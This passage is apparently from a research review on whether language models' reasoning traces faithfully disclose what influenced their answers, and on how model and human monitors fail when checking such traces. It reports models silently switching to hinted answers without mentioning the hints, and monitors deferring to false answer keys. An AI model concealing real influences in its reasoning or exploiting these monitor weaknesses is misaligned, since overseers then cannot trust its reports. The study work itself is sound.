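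An unstated premise is harder to notice than an open appeal to fact. The model may have read "mammals" as "land mammals". If so, the trace accurately reports that step but omits why the model chose that reading. Maraia and colleagues found the same fault in the trace about cows and birds. Steered models often had to invent falsehoods, such as Messi's career in basketball, because they were justifying factually wrong answers. A model with belief bias can use true statements, because the belief it is justifying, that whales do not walk, is true.

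Cox and colleagues use the term non-entailment for a conclusion that does not follow from its premises. The premises are all present and correctly stated, so a reader who checks only whether the model used them will find nothing wrong. The error is even harder to notice when the answer is right. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a maths problem for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers with n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that after a "careful examination of the constraints" no solution existed for any n of 2 or more. The conclusion was true, but the trace contained no such examination.

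An answer that doesn't match sound reasoning is the easiest of these faults to detect automatically. Wan and colleagues had four other models name the answer each trace supported, then compared the majority's choice with the original model's answer. This comparison would miss the trace about land mammals, because its reasoning and answer agree.

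## Whether traces disclose what influenced the answer

Readers cannot tell from the text alone that the trace about land mammals leaves out a disbelief in walking whales. Researchers can establish such an omission when they control the influence, for example by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

### Hints that change an answer

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a question once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, then count the traces that acknowledge the hint:

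disclosure rate = switches with an acknowledged hint / all switches

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using cues such as an expert's supposed opinion, and found that the written reasoning didn't mention the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), their main results were that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

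Young used the same kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the six hints consisted of text, and with those the models switched to the wrong answer about a third of the time. Of the 10,276 resulting traces, 69.7% acknowledged the hint. The rate ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the hint:

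| What the hint said | Trace relied on the hint (one judge) | Trace acknowledged it (key phrases, then a panel) |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

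For the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint. For the second, a program accepted any trace with certain key phrases, and three other models judged the rest. Nearly every trace in the professor condition passed the second check, but only about half passed the first. In the traces that passed only the second, the model probably mentioned the professor and then argued for the same answer for other reasons. An overseer could learn from such a trace that the hint was present, but not that it had determined the answer.

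DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% with Young's main judge, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model itself may have changed. A disclosure rate is therefore specific to the combination of model, hints and judge used to measure it.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they recognised. That seems too strong, since a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

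A model that switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint was also not necessarily influenced by it. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model's answer will sometimes change to the hinted option for unrelated reasons. In those cases, the trace has no influence to disclose. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) distinguishes what the experiment establishes, that the answer differed and the trace did not mention the hint, from the inference that the model chose the answer first and wrote the trace to fit it.

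OpenAI's 2025 monitorability tests use repetition to reduce the problem of chance switches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the tests to a newer model, describes 30 responses with each cue and 30 without. Researchers use some responses to find the cues that change the model's behaviour and others to score the monitor. Without this split, they would select cues that seemed powerful by luck, then mark the monitor down for missing an influence that barely existed.

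### Omission and falsehood

A trace can leave out a cause and still be true as far as it goes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse such incompleteness with unfaithfulness. The three small chat models in their study failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of switches. The researchers then drew 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention it. If n responses switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, that chance is

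1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the figure for Gemma 3 4B rose to about 0.9 for 16 responses. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and with hints in metadata or visual markers the figure hardly rose at all.

Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as evidence that models disclose more with a larger budget, but the extra budget consists of more attempts, not longer traces. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. An overseer normally reads one trace, and at that rate would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

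Their other argument is stronger. They report that a hint can influence the answer partly through a trace that never mentions it, because the hint changes the reasoning and the reasoning changes the answer. If the belief shaped the trace about land mammals in the same way, an overseer will not find the belief there, but can still find and reject the narrowed premise through which it influenced the answer.

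### A planted argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, interfere with the trace instead of the question. They let a model answer normally, then ask again and begin its reasoning for it with a plausible but flawed argument for another answer. A passage's stance is the answer it supports. An output has stance consistency if the reasoning, any explanation and the answer share a stance, or if the text identifies what was wrong before it changes sides. The reasoning has causal influence if the planted argument changes the stance of the model's later reasoning or of its answer. Writing χ for consistency, κ for influence, o for the normal output and o′ for the altered one, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model is faithful on a problem if

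χ(o) × χ(o′) × κ(o, o′) = 1

Suppose a model normally calls the whale argument valid, and the researchers plant the thought that whales have no legs, so the argument is invalid. A model that adopts this thought and answers "invalid" passes the test, although its answer is wrong. A model that ignores the planted lines and derives "valid" without mentioning them fails. A model that openly rejects the planted lines and returns to "valid" also fails under the formula as written, because neither stance has changed. That seems perverse, since an overseer would want this response.

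Across 12 models and 7,186 problems, 49.7% of the outputs that Han and colleagues could score were unfaithful. Most failures were unexplained changes of stance after the interference, and inconsistency in the normal outputs was comparatively rare, so the figure does not mean that half of ordinary traces are unfaithful. On logic problems, an average of 58% of outputs passed, ranging from 9% for GPT-OSS-120B to 89% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest disclosure rate of Young's 12 models but the second-lowest overall score in *RFEval*. A model that discloses a hint in the question may therefore still abandon an argument in its own trace without explanation.

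Training seems to matter more than size. In two families of small models, adding reinforcement learning to training on worked examples lowered the score from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. Han and colleagues suggest this is because the rewards depend on format and the final answer, so a model can earn them with a trace that contradicts itself.

### Explanation and monitoring

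In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argued against treating traces as explanations, a practice they found in 244 of the 1,000 recent papers they surveyed. They require an explanation to be sound, to affect the answer, and to disclose every relevant cause. A Transformer computes along many paths at once, so one sequential account is bound to leave some out. They also cite the hint experiments, including Turpin and colleagues' finding that a pattern in the position of the correct options cut accuracy by as much as 36%.

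In another of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of table lookup, but when asked how, it described carrying digits. This is good evidence against explanations that a model gives afterwards, but little evidence about reasoning that it writes on the way to an answer, a distinction Ericsson and Simon insisted on for people. Requiring soundness also makes their definition of faithfulness stricter than the one most experimenters use. Under it, "whales swim, so the argument is invalid" is unfaithful even if it names the exact cause of the answer.

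Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete but argue that monitors can still learn enough from them to be useful. They give two reasons: long chains of steps have to pass through the trace (necessity), and models tend to write their reasoning down even on tasks they could do without doing so (propensity). They consider propensity less dependable, and concede that even on a hard task the visible part of the reasoning may look harmless.

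*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, provides the best evidence that traces disclose an influence when the model has to write in order to use it. METR gave three models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to decipher, such as an email that described a puzzle and said to add 4 to its solution. In 21,272 traces where the model could not have used the clue without writing, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned a clue.

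This was a relaxed standard. In METR's hypothetical example, a trace attributes a multiplication to a dream and then carries it out. The trace passes because it includes the steps, even though it misstates where they came from. The models' traces did not reliably disclose the use of a clue, even a complex one. To make the models rely on the clues, METR also used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt, which may have made disclosure more likely.

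Emmons and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini models in 2025. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, extended the test to 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint gave the answer, while a complex one might describe it as the letter (X + I + H) mod 4, counting A as 0. (The letters are 23, 8 and 7, which sum to 38 and leave a remainder of 2, so the answer is C.) Compared with no hint, simple hints raised the rate of silent switching by 3 to 38 percentage points, and complex hints raised it by at most 5. But the models seldom followed complex hints. Dhoot acknowledges that they may have been unable or unwilling to use them, in which case they had little to conceal.

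A trace may not show when the model settled on its answer, even if the task needs written reasoning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used activations to estimate when an answer was settled, and found that traces tended to match that timing less well where written reasoning improved accuracy more.

The two sides have mostly studied different cases. Hint experiments use questions a model can answer in a few words and cues it can easily follow, and they show that traces omit causes of the answer. METR's experiments with complex clues show that a model has to write out its work when a computation is too hard to do without it. These results are compatible, and explaining why a model rejected a three-line argument is closer to the case in the hint experiments.

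Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that openly relied on misleading metadata and a monitor that judged this reasonable. A monitor might just as easily accept "whales do not walk" as a sensible remark in a trace.

### Replacing the whales

A prior belief is not a sentence in the prompt, so researchers cannot delete it. They can keep the form of the argument and replace its subject matter:

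> All zimons glork. Blargs are zimons. Therefore, blargs glork.

If a model calls this version valid and the whale argument invalid, the subject matter influenced its verdict, and researchers can check whether the trace for the whale argument mentions this influence. Lampinen and colleagues and *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* both included nonsense versions but compared only the verdicts. No published study seems to have checked the traces.

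The closest study is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which examined decisions about jobs, loans and university admissions. The researchers changed one attribute of an application, kept the pairs in which the decision flipped, and checked whether the model had cited that attribute as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the application included a sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The model mentioned religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application but judged that other factors outweighed the same ratio in the other.

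The 12.4% is hard to interpret because many flips probably happened by chance. The published effect and p-value imply roughly 350 flips among 2,500 applications, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, as many as 260 of the 350 may have had nothing to do with religion.

A test of belief bias would face the same difficulty, and running each argument many times would help. Suppose a model answers "invalid" in 18 of 30 attempts at the whale argument and 3 of 30 at the nonsense version. Sampling error aside, the subject matter caused at least 15 of the 18 wrong answers. If 6 of the 18 traces give the fact that whales do not walk as a reason, at least 9 leave out an influence on the answer, though the researchers would not know which ones.

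Nonsense words change more than believability, however. A model may find them harder to keep apart or take them as a sign of a logic exercise, and Lampinen and colleagues found that both people and models were slightly inclined to call nonsense arguments valid. It would help to add a third version with a believable conclusion, such as "all mammals breathe, whales are mammals, therefore whales breathe." If the model accepts this version and the nonsense one but rejects the one about walking, disbelief is the likely cause.

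The researchers would also have to decide what counts as disclosure. A trace containing "Whales do not walk, so this is invalid" clearly counts. Arcuschin and colleagues would also count a trace in which the belief is mentioned and dismissed as irrelevant, but Young's main judge would look for signs that the answer depended on it. The results for the professor's opinion suggest that this choice could change the disclosure rate a great deal.

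### Why a belief may need no written steps

Models have the strongest beliefs about familiar subjects, where they also depend least on written reasoning. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, written reasoning raised the accuracy of three small models by 13 to 28 percentage points on algebra problems. On questions of everyday knowledge, its effect ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 14.

Written reasoning greatly reduced belief bias on syllogisms in models such as Qwen2.5-7B, but those models needed the steps to reach the logical answer against their beliefs. To answer "invalid" from belief, a model needs only to know that whales do not walk. The overseer can therefore rely least on the necessity argument in the case that matters here, when the model goes by belief and gets the answer wrong.

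In METR's terms, such a belief resembles a clue that states the answer. METR's detector still detected the use of these clues about 99% of the time. But detection was easier there because the models could not solve the maths problems without the clues, and a correct answer with no real derivation looks suspicious. A faulty derivation about whales, by contrast, takes only three lines and can look complete.

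Checking that the trace and the answer agree would not help much either, because Wan and colleagues found that the two disagreed mostly when the model's initial belief was weak.

When a model can solve a task without writing out its reasoning, disclosure depends on its propensity to disclose. Dhoot found that almost all the models could solve short deductive puzzles without writing, yet concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and puzzle type, including those where silence would not have hurt performance. That is encouraging, but the models were disclosing a hint in the prompt, which is easier to recognise as an outside influence than something they take to be true. The range of tasks where disclosure depends on propensity is also growing. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimate that the length of task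 a model can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year.

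## Model monitors checking reasoning when they know the answer

A monitor can reject a narrowed premise, such as the one about land mammals, only if it checks the argument. But a monitor that knows the right answer can look competent by checking only the conclusion, and researchers often give monitors the right answer when testing them. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how much having the answer helps monitors find errors in the reasoning itself.

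### Right answers reached through errors

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and wrote their working in numbered steps. The researchers planted no errors. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated all of them. The lead author then decided whether each answer was right and which step, if any, first contained a false claim. Skipping a derivation did not count as an error.

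Of the solutions, 130 were correct throughout and 83 had a wrong answer. The other 24 had a correct answer but a false step in the reasoning, so a monitor that checks only answers would pass all 24.

Most of the 24 errors had little effect. Eight were in abandoned attempts or were later repaired, seven concerned side issues, and seven were slips that happened not to affect the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions. One was to a question that asked whether a property of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the question was about a resonance frequency. That also falls, so the answer was right by luck.

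These 24 make up 16% of the solutions with right answers, but the share can vary greatly with difficulty. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on synthetic maths problems where a program can check every step. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On new problems, 0.5% of the right answers came with an invalid trace when the problem needed 15 operations, and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) did when it needed 23, the hardest they tested. All the training traces were valid, and the models had no incentive to hide anything.

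In slightly more than half of those 750 traces, the arithmetic was correct and every symbol was defined, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem. For instance, one problem has 21 manatees in each salt marsh and 21 salivary glands in each manatee. A trace that adds the number of manatees where it needs the number of glands still gets the right total, because both numbers are 21.

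Such coincidences are more likely here than in ordinary maths because the arithmetic is modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible answers. The models were tiny by current standards (124 million parameters), so the 31.6% is weak evidence of how often large models do this. The rise from 0.5% matters more, since people tend to want monitors for harder problems than the ones they tested them on.

### What a certified answer adds

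Eight monitors, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read the physics solutions. A monitor "flagged" a solution if it reported an error, and it then had to name the first false step. Yeadon and colleagues varied what the monitors knew:

- **No answer:** the monitor saw only the problem and the solution.
- **Unverified answer:** it also saw the right answer, with a warning that this might be wrong.
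- **Certified answer:** the prompt described the same answer as known to be correct, and warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.
- **Revision:** the monitor gave a verdict without the answer, then saw the certified answer and could change its verdict.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of clean solutions passed. Random guessing would score 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.637 when given no answer, 0.712 with an unverified answer and 0.796 with a certified one. The higher scores need not mean that the monitors checked the reasoning better. A program that flagged a solution whenever its answer differed from the certified one would score 0.888 without reading the steps, because it would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and pass every clean one.

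The published averages imply roughly these flag rates:

| | No answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (83 solutions) | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer with an error (24) | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no error (130) | 34% | 24% |

Giving monitors the certified answer raised error detection by 29.9 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong. When the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, detection changed by −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0). So there is no evidence that the certified answer helped monitors catch these errors, and no firm evidence that it hurt.

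For solutions with right answers, the certificate seems to have changed how readily the monitors flagged solutions more than how well they told faulty ones from clean ones. With the certificate, they flagged fewer of both. Balanced accuracy on these solutions hardly changed, from 0.586 to 0.597, and the average flag rates give a d' (a measure of sensitivity) of about 0.5 with or without the certificate.

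The revision condition produced the same contrast. After seeing the certified answer, monitors flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had first passed, but only 18.0% of the faulty right-answer solutions they had first passed. They were much worse at locating errors than at detecting them, and correctly identified the first false step in 26% of faulty solutions when given no answer, 38% when given a certified answer and 42% after revision.

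The 24 solutions are weak evidence by themselves. For 16 of them, the label depended on the lead author's judgment. The people and models who set the labels also knew the right answers, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached those answers. If so, some solutions labeled "clean" contain errors, and the labels are partly affected by the same weakness being studied.

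### Changing only the certificate

A second experiment, with seven of the eight monitors, avoids most of these problems because the researchers left each solution alone and changed which answer was labeled correct in the prompt. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they labeled the solution's own answer correct. For 50 clean solutions, they labeled as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question.

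When a false certificate matched a faulty solution's answer, the monitors' flagging rate was 65.9 points lower than when a true certificate contradicted it, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. On clean solutions, a false certificate that conflicted with the answer raised the flagging rate by 58.0 points. Each effect had the same direction in all seven monitors.

The design has the same layout as the 1983 table, with an agreeing certificate in place of a believable conclusion. These are the approximate shares of solutions that the monitors passed:

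| | Certificate agrees with the answer | Certificate conflicts with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No error** | 76% | 18% |
| **Error** | 71% | 5% |

Yeadon and colleagues give the average differences as numbers but show the average rates only in a plot, so these figures combine the differences with the flag rates under true certificates. The top row is approximate because its starting point comes from all 130 clean solutions and all eight monitors. The counts for individual monitors would also fit rates of 60% and 2%, or 98% and 40%.

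The bottom row closely resembles the third experiment of 1983, in which people accepted 67% and 6% of invalid arguments. Figures within a row can safely be compared because the monitors read the same solutions both times. Comparing the rows is riskier because the faulty solutions mostly come from questions that the models found harder, and errors on hard questions may be harder to see. The valid and invalid problems in 1983 were matched. In the left column, the monitors seem barely able to tell sound reasoning from faulty reasoning, but nobody can calculate a trustworthy d' from that column because the solutions differ between rows and the monitors' cut-offs vary widely. The size of the interaction between error and agreement is uncertain for the same reasons.

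### How much deference is reasonable

The parallel with belief bias is also imperfect because the certificate gave the monitors useful information. In the 1983 study, only half the believable conclusions were valid, so believability did not indicate validity. Among the physics solutions, 45% contained an error, but only 16% of those with right answers did. A monitor that relies on the certificate should therefore be more likely to pass a solution that agrees with it. It must flag a solution whose answer conflicts with the certificate, because a wrong answer to a well-posed problem means the solution contains an error. Yeadon and colleagues grant that this dependence on the certificate is "not necessarily irrational".

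In 199 cases, a monitor passed a clean solution under the true certificate but flagged it under the false one. In 82.9% of these cases, the monitor placed the error in an interior step rather than the conclusion. This figure should be read with caution. The faulty solutions typically had 10 to 12 steps, and if the clean ones were about as long, a monitor that picked a step at random would choose an interior one about 90% of the time. The result is still troubling for an overseer, who would receive a specific complaint about a step that was sound according to the labels.

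Better evidence that the deference went too far comes from 177 cases in which a monitor had identified the exact false step without being given an answer. When monitors were later given a true certificate, they passed only 2 of these solutions. When they were given a false certificate that matched the wrong answer, they passed 98 (55.4%). A monitor that was unsure of its diagnosis could reasonably take the match as a sign that it had been mistaken, but one that had established that the step was false had no reason to, since the prompt warned that a right answer can follow a false step.

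Stronger monitors were not safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of the faulty solutions when given no answer and 27% when given the matching false certificate. Claude Fable 5 went from 83% to 19%. With the false certificate, both flagged fewer faulty solutions than the most lenient of the other monitors did with no answer (37%). False certificates can also arise without an experimenter creating them. Of the 99 exam questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had official answers that they judged wrong or physically defective.

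A monitor has less reason to defer when it already has decisive evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four models as judges of whether another model had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. The researchers added a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a verdict, always the opposite of the judge's own earlier one. The note overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

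In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required, but still failed the work. A language model that compared the runs classified 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as cases like this, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also shifted much more when told in a note that a fault was present than when asked to check for one.

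### When the monitor supplies its own answer

A test of belief bias in the strict sense should use a monitor whose confidence in the conclusion comes from its own knowledge. The syllogism experiments are such a test in a way, because a model that judges a syllogism is checking someone else's argument. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test that uses full reasoning traces, varies validity and believability independently, and doesn't give the monitor the answer, though two studies come close.

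In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges would follow an answer key that contradicted their beliefs. Thirteen models graded answers to factual questions against a supplied reference, which the researchers sometimes replaced with a wrong one. The correct grade then depended only on whether the answer matched the wrong reference. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Rejecting every answer would score 50%, and the judges did often reject answers that matched the replacement. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge itself believed, so the judges could do the task when it did not conflict with their beliefs.

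This is premise override by a judge, and it seems to contradict the physics results, in which monitors deferred to the supplied answer. The most likely explanation is that the monitors held stronger beliefs here. Models have learned basic science well, and a random replacement is often absurd. Few monitors would have a strong belief about a very hard physics question, and the false certificates there were answers that a leading model had reached. Consistent with this, GPT-4o scored 77.1% when the replacement was wrong but plausible. If this explanation is right, a monitor reading an argument about whales will rely on its own beliefs.

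Reasoning helped here as it did with syllogisms, though these judges graded answers rather than arguments. With random replacements, Qwen3-30B scored 49.3% without thinking mode and 85.2% with it, and GPT-5 scored 95.3%.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested how models grade arguments. They made 1,001 flawed solutions by taking correct solutions to maths problems and damaging the reasoning while keeping the answer. They deleted a step, shuffled the steps, removed a premise from the problem, or had a model write a circular argument. The graders received no answer key but could easily work out the answer themselves.

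All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They correctly graded at least 90.5% of solutions when the reasoning and the answer were both right, and at least 97.4% when both were wrong. When the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right, Claude Fable 5 did best, grading 83.4% correctly, while GPT-5 got 51.6% and OpenAI's older o1 got 25.2%. The gap between solving problems and grading these flawed solutions was much smaller for 195 people given easier problems from the same collection, who solved 80.8% of the problems and graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly.

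In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution gives the distance remaining after the first stop as 40 miles, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap but concluded that the student had "internally used the 15-mile information". This is similar to a reader silently supplying the missing premise in the roses argument.

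That decision was also rather sensible. Missing steps were the hardest flaw for the models to detect, and people did little better than chance on them. The grading rubric mentioned logical leaps, but none of its six worked examples gave a skipped step as a reason for a lower grade. The physics study would not have counted a skipped step as an error. The low scores therefore partly reflect a disagreement about how complete a solution has to be. The models detected most of the circular arguments, which are clearly worse reasoning.

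Sun and colleagues tested whether the right answer itself caused the leniency by adding 1 to the final answer in flawed solutions that four open models had approved. Depending on the model, 50.5% to 87.3% of the verdicts changed to "invalid". This shows how much the verdict depends on the answer, but not that the graders then noticed the original flaw, because the altered answer was a new error that they were right to reject.

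The researchers also trained a probe to predict from the models' activations whether the reasoning was valid. On flawed solutions that GPT-OSS-20B went on to approve, the probe's estimate that the solution was valid started near 50% and rose above 80% as the model wrote its assessment. They interpret this as the right answer gradually overriding the model's judgment of the reasoning. However, they trained the probe only on cases where the model's verdict was correct, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead of validity. In that case, the rise would show only that the model was moving toward approving the solution.

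Training a model specifically to check steps did not solve the problem. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and developers use the scores to train other models. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 93.8% of solutions with wrong reasoning and wrong answers, but only 67.8% of those with wrong reasoning and right answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels may be the cause. Developers often label a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A capable model can recover from a bad step, which then gets a good label. The checker would learn to judge steps by the answers they lead to, even without seeing an answer key.

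### The reasons judges give

Reading a monitor's explanation may not reveal undue deference, though the evidence comes mostly from older models that compared two pieces of writing. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o chose the first of two answers 72% of the time when a label dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its justifications, instead citing qualities such as clarity and completeness.

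Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the test with six judges, on factual answers and on short stories. In 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and material, no justification mentioned the date, and in two more at most 5% did. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date when judging stories, although its choices shifted by 71 points. Only Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B often mentioned it, in 46% and 57% of cases on factual answers, and their choices there still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, report that misleading labels on summaries also change how judges explain their rankings.

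These justifications were unlikely to be faithful, because the judges had to choose first and give a brief reason afterwards. A monitor that reasons before its verdict may reveal more. In the study by Brown and colleagues, the Claude judges often stated the correct conclusion before overriding it, so anyone who read the whole record could see that the verdict contradicted the evidence. A developer who collects only verdicts and one-line reasons would miss this.

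## People checking reasoning whose conclusion they accept

A developer who doubts a model monitor's verdicts can have people read the reasoning instead. These readers have their own opinion of the conclusion, and they often know that the model is usually right. Recent experiments show how much each affects what readers notice.

### Planted errors and agreeable verdicts

For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one picture and a short description of a social situation, with a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. In some cases, the reasoning contained a planted error (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict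 and their trust in the system on seven-point scales.

Trust rose with agreement (r = .82), and people who agreed more reported fewer errors (r = −.29). The question about errors came first, so people may have disagreed with the verdict because they had found an error. The correlations therefore don't show that agreement made anyone careless, and Park and colleagues also decline to conclude that it reduces attention.

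Their appendix has better evidence because they also varied the verdict. Each situation came from a benchmark that labels it acceptable or unacceptable, and the model's verdict either matched that label or contradicted it. When the reasoning was clean, average agreement was 5.86 if the verdict matched the label and 2.54 if it contradicted it. The table shows how many people reported an error, along with d′, where H is the rate of error reports for flawed reasoning and F is the rate for clean reasoning.

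| | Matching verdict | Contradicting verdict | d′, matching | d′, contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4% | 27% | | |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

When people agreed with the verdict, they found fewer errors but also raised far fewer false alarms. They could tell errors from sound reasoning as well as when they disagreed with the verdict, and possibly better. The verdict seems mainly to have changed how readily they reported an error.

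The d′ values are rough. The 4% probably comes from about 100 people, and if the true rate were 10%, d′ for contradictions would fall from 1.9 to 1.4. Each person gave only one answer, so the figures pool people with different cut-offs. The two versions of a situation also needed different reasoning, because their arguments supported opposite verdicts.

Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable. Someone who is sure a moral verdict is wrong can infer that the argument for it has a false premise or a bad step, even if they can't find the flaw. The researchers counted such a reader as mistaken whenever their own checks had found no flaw in the reasoning.

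For an overseer, a reader's flag is stronger evidence of a flaw when the reader agrees with the trace's verdict, but a pass is weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound. Suppose half the traces contain a contradiction and the rest are clean. When readers agree with the verdict, 93% of the traces they flag are flawed, but so are 32% of those they pass. When they disagree, the figures are 75% and 20%.

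Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. When it used confident phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% when the wording was neutral. Agreement and trust hardly changed. The error-reporting rates appear to include responses to reasoning without errors, so confident wording may have made errors harder to notice, or may only have made people less inclined to report errors, whether or not there were any.

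### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer, such as a person, can check a stronger model. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could talk to a model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* to find out why.

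On MMLU questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy is more accurate than the model alone only while people know things the model doesn't. The correlation is modest evidence that people did this, since they probably also send more messages about questions they find hard. On questions about long stories that nobody had time to read, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

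In the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe a preliminary experiment using questions that few participants could answer unaided, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

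People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after the conversation. That 71% is significantly lower than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, but in 20 of those 72 the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. The published totals imply that people also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Because the model's direct answer was right three times as often as it was wrong, these rejections outnumbered the corrections.

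Half the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers.

People had more time and better sources in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions each. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, gave another estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

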